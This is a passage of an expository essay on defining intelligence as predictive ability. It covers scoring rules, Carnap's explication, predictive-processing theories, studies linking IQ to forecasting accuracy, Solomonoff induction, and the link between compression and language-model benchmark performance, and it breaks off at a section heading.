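# Intelligence Defined as Prediction, and the Limits Set by Inputs and Algorithms

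## What is claimed, and how a prediction is scored

Intelligence as prediction is the view that a mind is intelligent to the degree that it assigns good probabilities to things it has not yet observed. Philosophers of mind, neuroscientists and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have all defended versions of it. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) compares it with five rival definitions: whatever IQ tests measure, the capacity to solve complex problems, the collection of rewards, adaptation to an environment, and efficiency in learning. The choice of definition matters because arguments about what minds and machines could ever do often depend on what "intelligence" means. Someone who defines it as prediction will treat any limit on prediction as a limit on intelligence.

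### Three claims that come apart

Two further claims often accompany the definition, and people who argue about it tend to run all three together.

The definition proposes using the word "intelligence" to mean predictive ability, so one mind is more intelligent than another when it predicts better. As a definition, it can't be refuted by observation. The claim about inputs is that a mind can predict only what its inputs carry information about. A prisoner in a windowless cell who knows only the date, for example, can do no better at predicting today's weather than give the seasonal average. The claim about algorithms is that, within that limit, how well a mind predicts depends on the quality of its procedure and not on raw computing power. Mathematics can settle much of the claim about inputs, but testing the claim about algorithms requires measurements of actual systems.

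A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others. Someone who thinks that intelligence is success in reaching goals can still accept that inputs limit prediction. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) argues against the idea that a machine could rapidly make itself vastly more intelligent, and treats better prediction as part of what greater intelligence means. He traces predictive performance to four factors: how accurately a system computes its inferences, how fast it computes them, what it assumed before seeing any data, and the data. Accuracy cannot exceed perfect calculation, and hardware limits speed. Benthall concludes that further improvement would have to come chiefly from faster hardware and better data, which fits the claim about inputs and contradicts the claim about algorithms.

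Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares treat prediction as only half of intelligence in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The other half is steering, which means choosing actions that bring about one outcome rather than another. They also expect that more computing power and data may fix a system's prediction mistakes with no other change, which is hard to reconcile with the claim about algorithms.

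### The terms

A prediction, as the word is used here, is a probability assigned to something the predictor has not observed, whether it lies in the past, present or future. A gardener who wakes behind closed shutters makes a prediction when she assigns a probability to rain last night, rain now or rain this afternoon. This sense is wider than the ordinary one, which covers only the future, but it is common in the literature. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, count a reader's anticipation of the next word on a web page, even though somebody typed that word long before.

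Her inputs are everything she can use from outside herself, including the sound on the roof, the barometer on the wall, and a notebook with years of her rainfall records. If she puts a hand out between the shutters, that is an experiment, and its result is also an input.

Her algorithm is the procedure that turns these inputs into a probability. She might check how far the barometer fell overnight, look up how often rain followed such a fall, and use that frequency as her forecast. Her neighbour, with an identical barometer and a copy of the notebook, has the same inputs but might use a different algorithm, such as expecting the same weather as yesterday.

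Compute is the number of elementary calculations a predictor performs to learn a rule (going through the notebook in the winter) or to apply it (this morning's lookup). A clerk who did the gardener's lookup a thousand times faster would get the same figure sooner. Extra compute improves the forecast only if the procedure can use it.

The term "superintelligence" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His 2014 book of that name defines it as a mind that thinks far better than humans do "in virtually all domains of interest", a definition that Benthall quotes and calls fuzzy. Bostrom's earlier *How Long Before Superintelligence?* required it to be much smarter than even the most capable people in nearly every field, and counted wisdom and social skills among these as well as creativity in science. A superintelligence would therefore forecast the gardener's rain better than any meteorologist,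 and would also outdo the best lawyers and diplomats at their own work.

Neither wording mentions prediction, and neither specifies whether such a mind's powers would come from better algorithms or more compute. Bostrom's book allows for both. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 5*, the forms he distinguishes include speed superintelligence, which does only what a human could do, but faster, and quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot. Bostrom's "domains" are fields of activity, whereas a predictor's domain, in the sense that matters for the claim about inputs, is the set of questions about which its inputs carry information. The gardener's domain, for example, includes this afternoon's rain but not tonight's lottery numbers.

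### The log score

An 80% forecast of rain is neither right nor wrong, whether or not it rains, so comparing forecasters requires a score. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that the obvious score, the probability each forecaster gave to what happened, fails because it rewards exaggeration. Suppose it rains after 80 of every 100 mornings with the same readings, and no other available information separates the wet days from the dry. A forecaster who always announces 100% scores 1 on wet days and 0 on dry days, an average of 0.8. A forecaster who honestly announces 80% scores 0.8 on wet days and 0.2 on dry days, an average of 0.68. (The supplement prints 0.64, which leaves out the dry days, but the conclusion still holds.)

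The log score removes the incentive. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A lower score is better, and with base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit. Meteorologists call it the ignorance score (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). Some authors reverse the sign so that higher is better, as Gneiting and Raftery (2005) do for scoring rules in general in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. Three forecasters predicting the gardener's rain would score as follows.

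| Forecast of rain | Score on a wet day (bits) | Score on a dry day (bits) | Average when rain is 80% likely (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.32 | 2.32 | 0.72 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 6.64 | 1.34 |

One day's score is weak evidence of who is the better forecaster. On a wet day, the forecaster who said 99% scores best. But over a hundred days with the same forecasts, the twenty dry days add about 133 bits to his loss, far more than he avoided on the eighty wet ones, and he finishes behind even the forecaster who said 50%.

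One line of calculus shows that 80% beats every other answer, not just the two in the table. A forecaster who announces a probability q has an average score of −0.8 log₂ q − 0.2 log₂(1 − q). The slope of this curve is proportional to 0.2/(1 − q) − 0.8/q, which is zero only at q = 0.8, and the curve rises on either side. The same argument works for any true probability. Statisticians call a score strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by announcing exactly what she believes. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that any two minds with the same starting information should converge on the same probabilities as their predictions improve, since there is only one best answer.

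The honest forecaster's average of 0.72 bits is called the entropy. It is the lowest average log score possible for a forecaster who knows only the true probabilities. An even chance has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no question. An event that is 99% likely has an entropy of 0.08 bits, and a certainty has zero. Any excess over the entropy comes from forecasting the wrong probabilities. The forecaster who said 50% averaged 0.28 bits a day too many, and the one who said 99% averaged 0.62 too many. If the gardener opens the shutters and sees black cloud, the probabilities change, and information theorists call the average reduction in bits from such new inputs mutual information.

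Raw scores from different places are therefore poor evidence of who predicts better. In a desert where it rains one day in a hundred, a forecaster who says "1%" every morning will average 0.08 bits. The best meteorologist in the gardener's village, given only the gardener's readings, cannot score nearly as well. A fair comparison of two minds requires asking both the same questions, and comparing their algorithms also requires giving both the same inputs.

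The oldest alternative to the log score is the quadratic score that Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, so lower is better. It is also strictly proper, and the honest 80% again does best, with an average of 0.16. But the forecaster who said 99% averages 0.20 and the one who said 50% averages 0.25, which reverses their order under the log score. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that all proper scores give the perfect forecaster the best expected score but can rank imperfect ones differently, even with unlimited data. Yudkowsky and Soares write that there is, roughly speaking, only one really good way to evaluate predictions, which is fair enough for the ideal case. But every real mind is an imperfect forecaster, and which of two such predictors is more intelligent may depend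 on the score.

The best reason to prefer the logarithmic score is that a forecaster's total doesn't depend on how the examiner divides up the questions. If the gardener gives rain an 80% chance, and strong wind a 50% chance if it rains, she has given "rain and strong wind" a 40% chance. If both arrive, the separate forecasts receive penalties of 0.32 and 1 bits, and the combined forecast receives a penalty of 1.32 bits. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, no other score that rewards honesty has this property. AI developers train their systems with the same score. Under it, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, and no later run of good forecasts can repair the average.

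### How to judge a definition

An exact score gives "predicts better" a clear meaning, but neither the score nor any experiment can show that intelligence is the ability to predict better. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced the same difficulty with the vague word "probability" in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He used the term "explication" for replacing an inexact concept with an exact one. In a passage that Chen quotes, he held that it makes no good sense to ask whether the result is right or wrong, and that one should ask instead whether it is satisfactory and whether it is more satisfactory than the alternatives.

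Carnap set four requirements for the new concept. It should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most uses, and its rules of use should be exact. It should be fruitful, which for Carnap meant that it helps state many general laws, and it should be as simple as the other three requirements permit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* emphasises that all four are matters of degree. They also trade off against one another. In Chen's example, defining intelligence as the time a person takes to run 100 metres is exact and simple but has nothing to do with what anyone means by the word.

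Carnap's example was "fish". In everyday speech the word once covered almost any animal that lived in the sea, including whales and seals. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept, which Carnap called "piscis", that excludes mammals. The new concept is less similar to the everyday one, but it lets zoologists state general laws. Whales breathe air and suckle their young, so hardly any general statement about the anatomy of fish could hold if whales counted as fish.

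Chen applies the same test to the predictive definition. It does best on fruitfulness, because anyone can check a prediction against what happens, whether a person or a machine made it. Chen has a reservation about exactness, because people tend to predict in relative terms ("the harvest will be better this year"), whereas AI systems produce numbers. The log score largely resolves this, since a person can put a probability on "better than last year" and then see whether it comes true. Chen grants the definition simplicity in a single sentence, which seems too generous, because it needs a choice of score and a choice of questions before it can rank anybody. The definition is weakest on similarity, because a program that only forecasts the weather would count as intelligent, and many people will object to that. They might come to accept it, as people came to accept that whales are not fish,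 but only if the definition leads to laws. Carnap warned that numbers alone don't guarantee this. He knew of psychological quantities with perfectly exact tests that researchers dropped because they never found laws connecting them to anything else.

Peter Strawson, an Oxford philosopher of ordinary language, thought the whole method evasive. He objected that to replace a familiar concept with a technical one is "to change the subject", not to solve a philosophical problem. Carnap replied that many such problems arise from the vagueness of ordinary words and disappear once the words are exact. He may be right about many of them, but the objection still has force against arguments that start from the predictive definition and draw conclusions about intelligence in the ordinary sense. Suppose someone proves that no mind, however good, can forecast next year's election above a certain accuracy.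 That is a limit on intelligence under the predictive definition. A listener who took "intelligence" to mean the ability to win the election would still need a separate argument that the limit applies to that ability.

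## Why intelligence has been defined as prediction

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knows every force in nature and the position of every object at a single instant. If it could also analyse all these data, he wrote in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, nothing would be uncertain to it, and it would see the future as plainly as the past. He thought astronomy gave a faint idea of such an intellect. Laplace was measuring the human mind against an ideal predictor, though he was not defining intelligence. He gave that predictor both complete inputs and the power to use them.

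Prediction became an engineering problem in the Second World War. An anti-aircraft shell takes many seconds to reach a bomber, so the gunner has to aim at where the bomber will be when the shell arrives. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow worked on a device that would estimate that position from the plane's recent path. Their work helped found cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), they and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth graded behaviour by the predictions it requires. A cat chasing a mouse has to anticipate only the mouse's path, while a person throwing a stone at a moving target has to anticipate the paths of both the target and the stone. The three men suggested that humans may differ from other mammals partly in how many such predictions they can combine.

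The neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás argued in *I of the Vortex* (2001) that the purpose of the brain is prediction. He held that nervous systems evolved in animals that move, because moving is dangerous for an animal that cannot anticipate what it will meet. His example was the sea squirt, which swims with the help of a simple brain as a larva, then fixes itself to a rock as an adult and digests most of that brain.

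Jeff Hawkins, a computer designer turned brain researcher, went further and based a definition of intelligence on the brain's purpose. In *On Intelligence* (2004), written with Sandra Blakeslee, he proposed that the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, stores sequences of past experience and uses them to predict what comes next. He asked readers to imagine that someone had secretly moved the knob on their front door a couple of inches. They would notice as soon as they reached for it, even though they had not been thinking about the knob. Hawkins inferred that the brain constantly predicts what the hand is about to feel. He judged a system's intelligence by how well it predicts rather than by whether it behaves like a person, since someone can lie still in the dark and think. Some AI researchers agree, including Henaff and colleagues, who write that "the essence of intelligence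 is the ability to predict" (quoted in Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens, *Intelligent Behaviour as Adaptive Control Guided by Accurate Prediction*, 2025).

### The brain as a minimiser of prediction error

Predictive processing is a family of theories that extends Hawkins's idea to perception, action and learning. Its best-known advocates, the neuroscientist Karl Friston and the philosophers Andy Clark and Jakob Hohwy, describe the brain as a hierarchy that runs the same loop at every level.

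Suppose a man is crossing his bedroom at night, and networks high in the hierarchy model the far wall as 2 metres away. They send a forecast of what his eyes should register down to the sensory areas. The sensory areas compare the forecast with the signals from his eyes and send back up only the difference, called the prediction error. If a faint glimpse suggests that the wall is 3 metres away, the error is 1 metre. The higher networks then revise the model and send down a new forecast, and the process repeats.

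How far the model shifts depends on precision, the inverse of a signal's variance. In the simplest case, the estimate moves by the error multiplied by the new signal's share of the total precision. If the man's expectation has a variance of 0.25 square metres, its precision is 4. A glimpse in the dark with a variance of 1 has a precision of 1, a fifth of the total, so his estimate moves by a fifth of a metre, to 2.2 metres. If turning on the lamp reduces the variance of what he sees to 0.01, its precision rises to 100, and the same error would move his estimate to 2.96 metres.

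He can also remove an error by acting. If he expects to feel the wall under his fingers and does not, he can reach further until he does. Over time, repeated errors also change the strength of the connections between neurons, so later predictions start out more accurate.

Friston holds that organisms keep down their surprise over the long run, and his measure of surprise is the log score under another name, applied to what the organism senses. (Critics reply that an animal could avoid surprise by staying in a dark, silent room.)

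Even if predictive processing is right about the brain, it doesn't define intelligence, because the loop would run in a dull brain as well as in a brilliant one. To define intelligence, one has to add that more intelligent minds make better predictions.

### The argument from survival

Tjøstheim and Stephens (2022) make the fullest philosophical case for adding it. They begin with a well-known rival definition by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who reviewed some 70 definitions and distilled them into one: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Tjøstheim and Stephens object that this does not explain how living things achieve their goals. They argue that living things do so by predicting, and the core of their argument has five steps.

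1. An organism survives only if it keeps its internal state, such as its temperature and energy supply, within limits. To do that it must act on its surroundings.
2. Acting takes time. Signals have to pass from the senses through the nervous system to the muscles, and the muscles then have to move the body.
3. Where the surroundings change faster than this, an organism that only reacts will act too late. A lion that runs to where the antelope is now will arrive after it has swerved. Such an organism must predict.
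4. Predictions differ in accuracy. More accurate ones lead to better choices of action, and so to better chances of surviving and reproducing.
5. Natural selection therefore favours accurate prediction in surroundings that change quickly.

Under this argument, some creatures can get by without much foresight. Bacteria at vents on the ocean floor have a steady supply of chemicals and meet few obstacles, so better prediction would help them little. Prediction is most needed when the obstacle can also predict. A felled tree stays where it is, but a crow that has watched another crow hide food may come back for it, and the owner may anticipate this and move the food first. Prediction also saves energy, because an animal that can foresee that an action will fail doesn't have to try it.

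Tjøstheim and Stephens treat accuracy as a combination of trueness and precision. A leopard's expectation that prey will come to a waterhole is true if prey comes, and it is more precise if the leopard expects an antelope in the early morning rather than some animal at some time of day. The two authors give no rule for trading trueness against precision, but the log score provides one. Lower scores are better, and a narrow expectation lowers the score only if it is also true. Suppose the antelope comes in one of ten possible hours. A predator that spreads its expectation evenly gives the right hour 10% and scores 3.32 bits, while one that gives it 50% scores 1 bit. A predator that puts 99% on a wrong hour has at most 1% left for the right one and scores at least 6.64 bits.

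General intelligence, in this account, is the ability to transfer accurate predictions from one context to another. The animal must discard the details of the place where it learned a pattern and keep what will hold elsewhere. The prediction becomes less precise, but it can still be better than a random guess. Tjøstheim and Stephens also include the ability to transform things in imagination, for example by mentally rotating an object to see whether it would fit a gap.

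Tjøstheim and Stephens illustrate the difference with an experiment on finches by Audet and colleagues (2016). They report that town birds did better than country birds at both problem solving and reversal learning, in which an animal has to drop a learned rule once the rewards change. Towns are noisy and busy, and construction keeps changing them, while the countryside tends to be more stable. Both groups predict their surroundings well enough to live there, so both count as intelligent, but the town birds' intelligence is more general. The finding fits the theory but doesn't really test it, because nobody measured the birds' predictions, and a town bird might solve more puzzles simply because strange objects frighten it less.

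The jumping spider *Portia* has great skill but little generality. It preys on other spiders, often by plucking their webs and varying the rhythm until the resident calms down. In one experiment, spiders viewed a lure from a raised platform, then had to choose between two paths when they could no longer see it. Almost all chose correctly on their only attempt. Yet *Portia* seems to learn little, and Tjøstheim and Stephens consider its intelligence high for a spider but narrow. Whether it is more intelligent than a country finch would depend on which predictions an examiner tested.

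### From needing prediction to being prediction

The five steps show at most that animals in changing surroundings need prediction. It does not follow that intelligence is prediction, just as a violinist's need for good hearing does not make musicianship a kind of hearing. Few people would conclude that intelligence is memory, although the same reasoning would support that conclusion. Animals need to remember where they found food and danger, and natural selection favours those with better memories because they make better choices.

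Tjøstheim and Stephens single out prediction because the other abilities serve it. On their view, perception, attention and memory matter because they improve predictions, and predictions matter because they help an animal choose what to do. But this makes prediction a means to choosing well, just as memory is a means to prediction, so by the same reasoning intelligence should be the ability to choose well.

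Tjøstheim and Stephens take roughly that step in their 2025 refinement, written with Poth. Poth and colleagues state that prediction alone is not sufficient, and they describe biological intelligence as adaptive control guided by accurate prediction. Control here means comparing the state an organism needs with the state it senses and acting to close the gap, as when a mammal shivers because it is too cold. Prediction lets the organism compare the likely results of several actions before trying any.

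They add a process they call re-concretisation, which turns an abstract solution back into particular actions. A crow that has always hidden its food among forest leaves may move to a riverbed where there are none. It has to recognise that other crows could still steal the food and then find a hiding place among the straws and banks. The crow may have to reconsider the goal too, since hiding food matters less in summer, when there is plenty for everyone.

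Poth and colleagues' refinement repairs the inference by tying a prediction's accuracy to its usefulness for action, which depends on the animal's needs and surroundings. A log score can be computed from forecasts and outcomes alone, but their definition also requires an account of what the organism is trying to do, which brings it much closer to Legg and Hutter's. They use it to distinguish animals from AI systems, which they describe as learning from fixed data, producing an output and then remaining inert. That description fits a program that answers one question at a time, but it applies less well to an AI agent that acts, observes the result and tries again.

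Defenders of the 2022 definition can also answer that they never claimed prediction and intelligence were identical. Tjøstheim and Stephens say only that accurate prediction approximates intelligence, and they list several things it leaves out, including impulse control, motivation, practical skill and creativity. Their example of creativity is a classic puzzle in which people have to make a candle holder from a few household items, including a small box. The solution is to use the box as a support instead of a container. A person might correctly predict, if asked, that the box would hold the candle, but never think to ask that question. For similar reasons, Chen includes the ability to benefit from predictions in his own definition.

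This answer is reasonable, but it weakens any argument that limits on forecasting are also limits on intelligence. If prediction only approximates intelligence, two minds at the same forecasting limit could still differ in what they invent, what they persist with and how well they act. A closer approximation would leave less room for these differences.

### IQ and the accuracy of forecasts

One way to test this definition is to see whether people who do well on intelligence tests also predict well. In *IQ, Genes, and Miscalibrated Expectations*, Dawson (2025) studied 3,946 people over 50 in England. Interviewers for a long-running survey of ageing had asked them how likely they were to live to a certain age, such as 75 or 85, in up to nine rounds between 2002 and 2019. Dawson compared their answers with the probabilities in official life tables. If the tables gave a woman a 70% chance of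 reaching 80 and she said 50%, her error was 20 points. He adjusted the errors for differences in health, lifestyle and inherited longevity, and measured IQ with memory, number and language tasks.

People with higher IQs made smaller errors. The University of Bath's *New IQ research shows why smarter people make better decisions* (2025) reports that the lowest 2.5% by IQ made errors more than twice as large as those of the top 2.5%. ScienceBlog's *Higher IQ Predicts Better Life Decisions* gives predicted errors of 26.37 points for people two standard deviations below the average IQ and 12.13 points for people two standard deviations above it.

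These figures appear to come from an analysis of genes, not from the test scores alone. Dawson calculated a score for each person from genetic variants associated with IQ, and looked only at the differences in IQ that this score predicts. Schooling and wealth cannot change a person's genes, so a link between these differences and forecasting errors suggests that IQ affects forecasts, provided that the genes affect forecasts in no other way. In most of his analyses, the gene-based estimates imply that errors shrink by about 14% to 21% for each standard deviation of IQ (15 points on the usual scale). With the test scores themselves, the figure is only about 6% to 14%. At that rate, the errors of people two standard deviations below the average would still be 1.3 to 1.8 times those of people two standard deviations above it.

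Dolan (2025) reports in *People with higher intelligence make more accurate predictions about their lifespan* that lower-scoring people also gave less consistent answers from one interview to the next. Dawson told Dolan that he had expected these people to be too optimistic, but they erred in both directions. Dawson's earlier study, *Looking on the (B)right side of life* (2023), had linked low cognitive ability to excessive optimism about money. Dawson also acknowledged that he had tested only older people on a single kind of question.

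Dawson compared people's forecasts with life tables, not with how long they actually lived. A woman who knows something about her health that the survey missed may be right to depart from the tables, but the method counts this as an error. Some of the difference may also come from inputs, since people who have seen life-expectancy figures have an advantage. *IQ, Expectations, and Choice* (2019) found a similar gap in knowledge. In a large, representative group of men, errors in forecasting inflation fell steadily as IQ rose, and neither education nor income explained the pattern. But men with low IQs also knew less about what inflation is, and tended to think of the prices of particular goods.

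Forecasting tournaments provide a stricter test, because they score forecasts against what happens. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) followed 743 volunteers who made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 questions over two years. One question was whether North Korea would test a nuclear device within a given three months. Scores used a version of Brier's rule, from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible). The volunteers averaged 0.30, better than the 0.53 they would have scored by giving every answer equal probability.

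Before each season, the volunteers took a set of tests. One was a short form of Raven's matrices, in which test-takers work out which shape completes a pattern. Psychologists use it to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems without relying on acquired knowledge. Because lower forecasting scores mean better forecasts, a negative correlation in the table means that people with more of the measured quality forecast more accurately.

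| Quality or condition | Correlation with forecasting error |
|---|---|
| Working in a team | −0.30 |
| Raven's matrices | −0.23 |
| All intelligence tests combined | −0.22 |
| Political knowledge | −0.22 |
| Training in probability | −0.17 |
| Open-minded thinking | −0.10 |

A correlation of −0.23 means that Raven's scores account for about 5% of the variation in accuracy. Measurement error weakens the correlation, but correcting for it with the reliabilities that Mellers and colleagues report strengthens it only to about −0.29. The correlation is probably stronger in the whole population, because correlations shrink when the people in a sample resemble one another. Every volunteer had a degree, and they averaged 8.56 out of 12 on Raven's matrices, compared with 7.07 for first-year students at the University of Toronto.

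Forecasting skill was stable. The 100 people who did best on the first 25 questions stayed ahead of the 100 who did worst for the rest of the tournament, by an average of about half a standard deviation. The correlation with Raven's matrices weakened from −0.22 on the first 50 questions to −0.10 on the last 50, as one would expect if practice makes up for some differences in ability. So good forecasters have a lasting skill that a test of fluid intelligence captures only partly. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* identifies some of the rest, finding that attention to base rates (how often events of a given kind happen) and skill in revising probabilities in light of evidence both predicted accuracy, even after allowing for general intelligence.

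Correlations like these bear on the first of Carnap's requirements, similarity to the everyday concept. If people who do well on intelligence tests were no better than others at forecasting, the predictive definition would seem to describe something other than what people ordinarily call intelligence. But a correlation cannot show that two things are the same. Height and weight are much more closely correlated than Raven's scores and forecasting skill, yet they are different things. Some of the overlap also comes from the tests themselves, since choosing the missing piece of a pattern is a prediction in the broad sense. Weak correlations do not refute the definition either, because a defender can reply that IQ tests measure intelligence poorly.

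Dawson's genetic results raise a further difficulty. If, as he believes, intelligence causes people to forecast their survival more accurately, then it is distinct from that accuracy. A defender could answer that IQ tests measure a general ability to predict, which people use in forecasting their survival as in all other predictions. That may be true, but it is an additional hypothesis, and the modest correlations in the tournament give it only limited support.

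Chen cites one of Carnap's examples of a successful replacement, the explanation of temperature as the motion of molecules. Physicists accepted this explanation both because hot things turned out to contain fast molecules and because it let them derive the laws relating the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. Research on human forecasters has so far found correlations that support the predictive definition, but no laws of that kind.

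## Measures of intelligence built on prediction

Two forecasters may rank differently depending on which questions they are asked. Some researchers have tried to avoid choosing questions by testing a mind on every possible one. There are infinitely many, so some must count more than others, and the usual proposal is to give the most weight to the simplest patterns. The mathematics of simplicity dates from the 1960s and also describes an ideal forecaster.

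### The shortest program

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, discuss a typical IQ test question: which number follows 2, 4, 6, 8? Most people answer 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k runs from 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. People choose 10 because the rule that produces it is simpler.

Kolmogorov complexity, named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, gives "simpler" an exact meaning. The complexity K(x) of a string of digits x is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that makes a chosen computer print x. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. The results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a trillion bits, because there are far fewer short programs than possible results.

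The chosen computer, called the reference machine, must be universal, meaning it can simulate any other computer given the right translation program. Changing the reference machine therefore raises the complexity of a string by at most the length of a translation program, and this length is the same for every string.

### Solomonoff's ideal forecaster

The American researcher Ray Solomonoff had already based a method of prediction on program lengths before Kolmogorov published his measure, as *Randomness* notes. Solomonoff induction considers every program that could have produced the data so far, and gives shorter programs more weight. Its starting probabilities, or prior, are

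M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every program p whose output begins with x,

where ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits. M(x) is the chance that the machine would print x if someone wrote its program by tossing a coin for each bit. The probability that the next digit is 1 is M(x1) divided by M(x), where x1 is the string x with a 1 added.

A toy machine that can only repeat a block of digits forever makes the sum short enough to do by hand. Each program begins with the length of the block (0 for one digit, 10 for two, 110 for three, and so on), followed by the block itself. For example, the program 1001 consists of 10, for two digits, and the block 01, so it prints 010101… A program is always twice as long as its block, so a one-digit block has a weight of 1/4, a two-digit block 1/16 and a three-digit block 1/64.

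Suppose the machine has printed 0101. The block 01 fits, with a weight of 1/16, and so does the block 0101, with a weight of 1/256. Both predict 0 next. Every longer block that starts with 0101 also fits. Together these weigh another 1/256, and they divide equally between 0 and 1. The total for 0 is 35/512 and the total for 1 is 1/512, so the forecast is 35/36 for 0. Applied from the first digit onwards, the method gives these forecasts:

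| Digit that appears | Probability it had | Log score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 2.00 |
| 0 | 3/4 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 35/36 | 0.04 |

The second digit is the only real surprise, since after a single 0 the simplest guess is more zeros. The total so far is 3.87 bits. It will stay below 4 bits for as long as the pattern lasts, because the 4-bit program 1001 alone contributes 1/16 to M.

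The same reasoning works on a universal machine, whose programs can compute anything that any computer can. If some program prints the whole sequence, the forecaster's total log score can't exceed the length of the shortest such program. The forecaster also can't make more mistakes than that program has bits, because each time it favours the wrong digit, it has given the right one a probability of at most 1/2, which adds at least 1 bit to the total score.

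Many things, like the gardener's rain, are partly random, and no forecaster can score below the entropy on average. For these, the limit applies to how much worse a forecaster scores than one who knows the true probabilities. If a 1,000-bit program can calculate those probabilities, Solomonoff's method has an expected total score at most 1,000 bits worse, or an average of at most a thousandth of a bit per day over a million days.

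The method needs the whole sum, not just the shortest program. According to *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity*, forecasts based on K alone fail completely.

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, because adding up the weights requires determining which programs will eventually print the data. Some programs run for a billion steps before printing the next digit, and others run forever without printing it. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell such programs apart. A computer can bring its estimate of M(x) closer to the true value by running more programs for longer, but it can't determine how close the estimate is.

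A cleverer program could not match the guarantee either. Given any forecasting program, someone can write a second one that runs the first and then prints whichever digit the first thought less likely. The forecaster is then wrong every time, about a sequence that a computer produced. (Legg proved a related result in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, that only complex programs can learn to predict all sequences up to a high complexity.)

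### Why predicting well is compressing well

Anyone who can predict a message can also shorten it. Suppose a sender and a receiver run the same forecaster. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 in proportion to the forecast for the first digit. She keeps the part assigned to the actual first digit, divides that part according to the next forecast, and so on. At the end she sends a number from the remaining interval. The receiver repeats the same divisions to recover the digits.

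The width of the last interval is the product of all the probabilities. Each binary digit halves the range the number could lie in, so a symbol with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is its log score. Rounding adds less than 2 bits to the whole message. With the toy forecaster, a thousand digits of 0101… would need only 5 bits, plus the bits that record the message's length.

Codes can also be converted into predictions. If a compression program makes a text 3 bits shorter when it ends in "a" than when it ends in "b", one can treat "a" as eight (2³) times as likely as "b". So the predictor with the lowest total log score on a text also gives the shortest code for it. This equivalence holds for any forecasts, though bad ones produce long codes. *Predictable Scale* (2025) describes it more narrowly, as holding when the forecasts match the true probabilities.

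### Do better compressors do better on tests?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, make this testable. They predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Models divide text into tokens differently, so researchers compare models by bits per character, which is the total log score divided by the number of characters. A model that averages 2.8 bits per token, with four characters to a token, scores 0.7 bits per character.

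The first results, from 2023 and 2024, suggested a linear relationship between how well models predict text and how well they score on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Huang and colleagues (2024) found that models' average benchmark scores rose almost linearly as their bits per character fell. In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) repeated the computer-code part of that work with newer models and did not find the same pattern. They suspected that the tests were at fault, since these covered only completing Python programs. Some models also lost marks because the marking software could not read their answers.

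Xuyang and colleagues therefore built a broader comparison of models with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. They measured compression on 17 million characters of code in nine languages. To exclude code the models had trained on, they used projects published between May and November 2024. The tests included writing, repairing and explaining programs, and working out what a program would do. Before testing, they trained every model briefly on 4,995 examples of properly formatted answers. For one small model, this cut blank answers on a test from 136 to 1.

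Bits per character then had a correlation of −0.956 with the logarithm of the combined score. On this curve, each equal reduction in bits per character multiplies the score by the same factor. Xuyang and colleagues suggest that the earlier straight lines were only sections of the curve. It has to flatten eventually, since no score can exceed 100%. Xuyang and colleagues chose the curve after comparing fits to the same data, so it needs testing on new models.

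The correlation is far stronger than the one between Raven's matrices and accuracy in the forecasting tournament, which was −0.23. But the volunteers were much alike, which weakens a correlation, while the models varied enormously in size. Larger models with more training data also tend to do better at everything, so the result doesn't show that compression causes the other skills. The fit was also much worse for single tasks than for the average score, especially for repairing code.

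These models had also received little or no training beyond text prediction. Developers now train models further by rewarding them for completing tasks, which can improve their test scores without improving their compression of ordinary text. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) extends the idea to models that use tools and check their work, by counting how many extra bits of help a whole system needs to reach an acceptable result. *Information Capacity* (2025) measures a model's efficiency by dividing its saving in file size by the logarithm of the number of calculations it uses.

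Some patterns are simple in Kolmogorov's sense, but ordinary compression software doesn't detect them. For example, a short program can print the digits of π, but ZIP compression hardly shrinks them. *SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on sequences chosen to have a hidden rule. Of three systems designed to forecast series of numbers, one predicted the last digit of such binary sequences 70% of the time, while the other two barely reached 50%, no better than a coin toss. Language models that had to write a formula for harder sequences often just returned the sequence itself. The named models include Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. Still, the test distinguishes finding a rule from noticing repetition, unlike measuring bits per character on ordinary text.

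### Gamez's measure P

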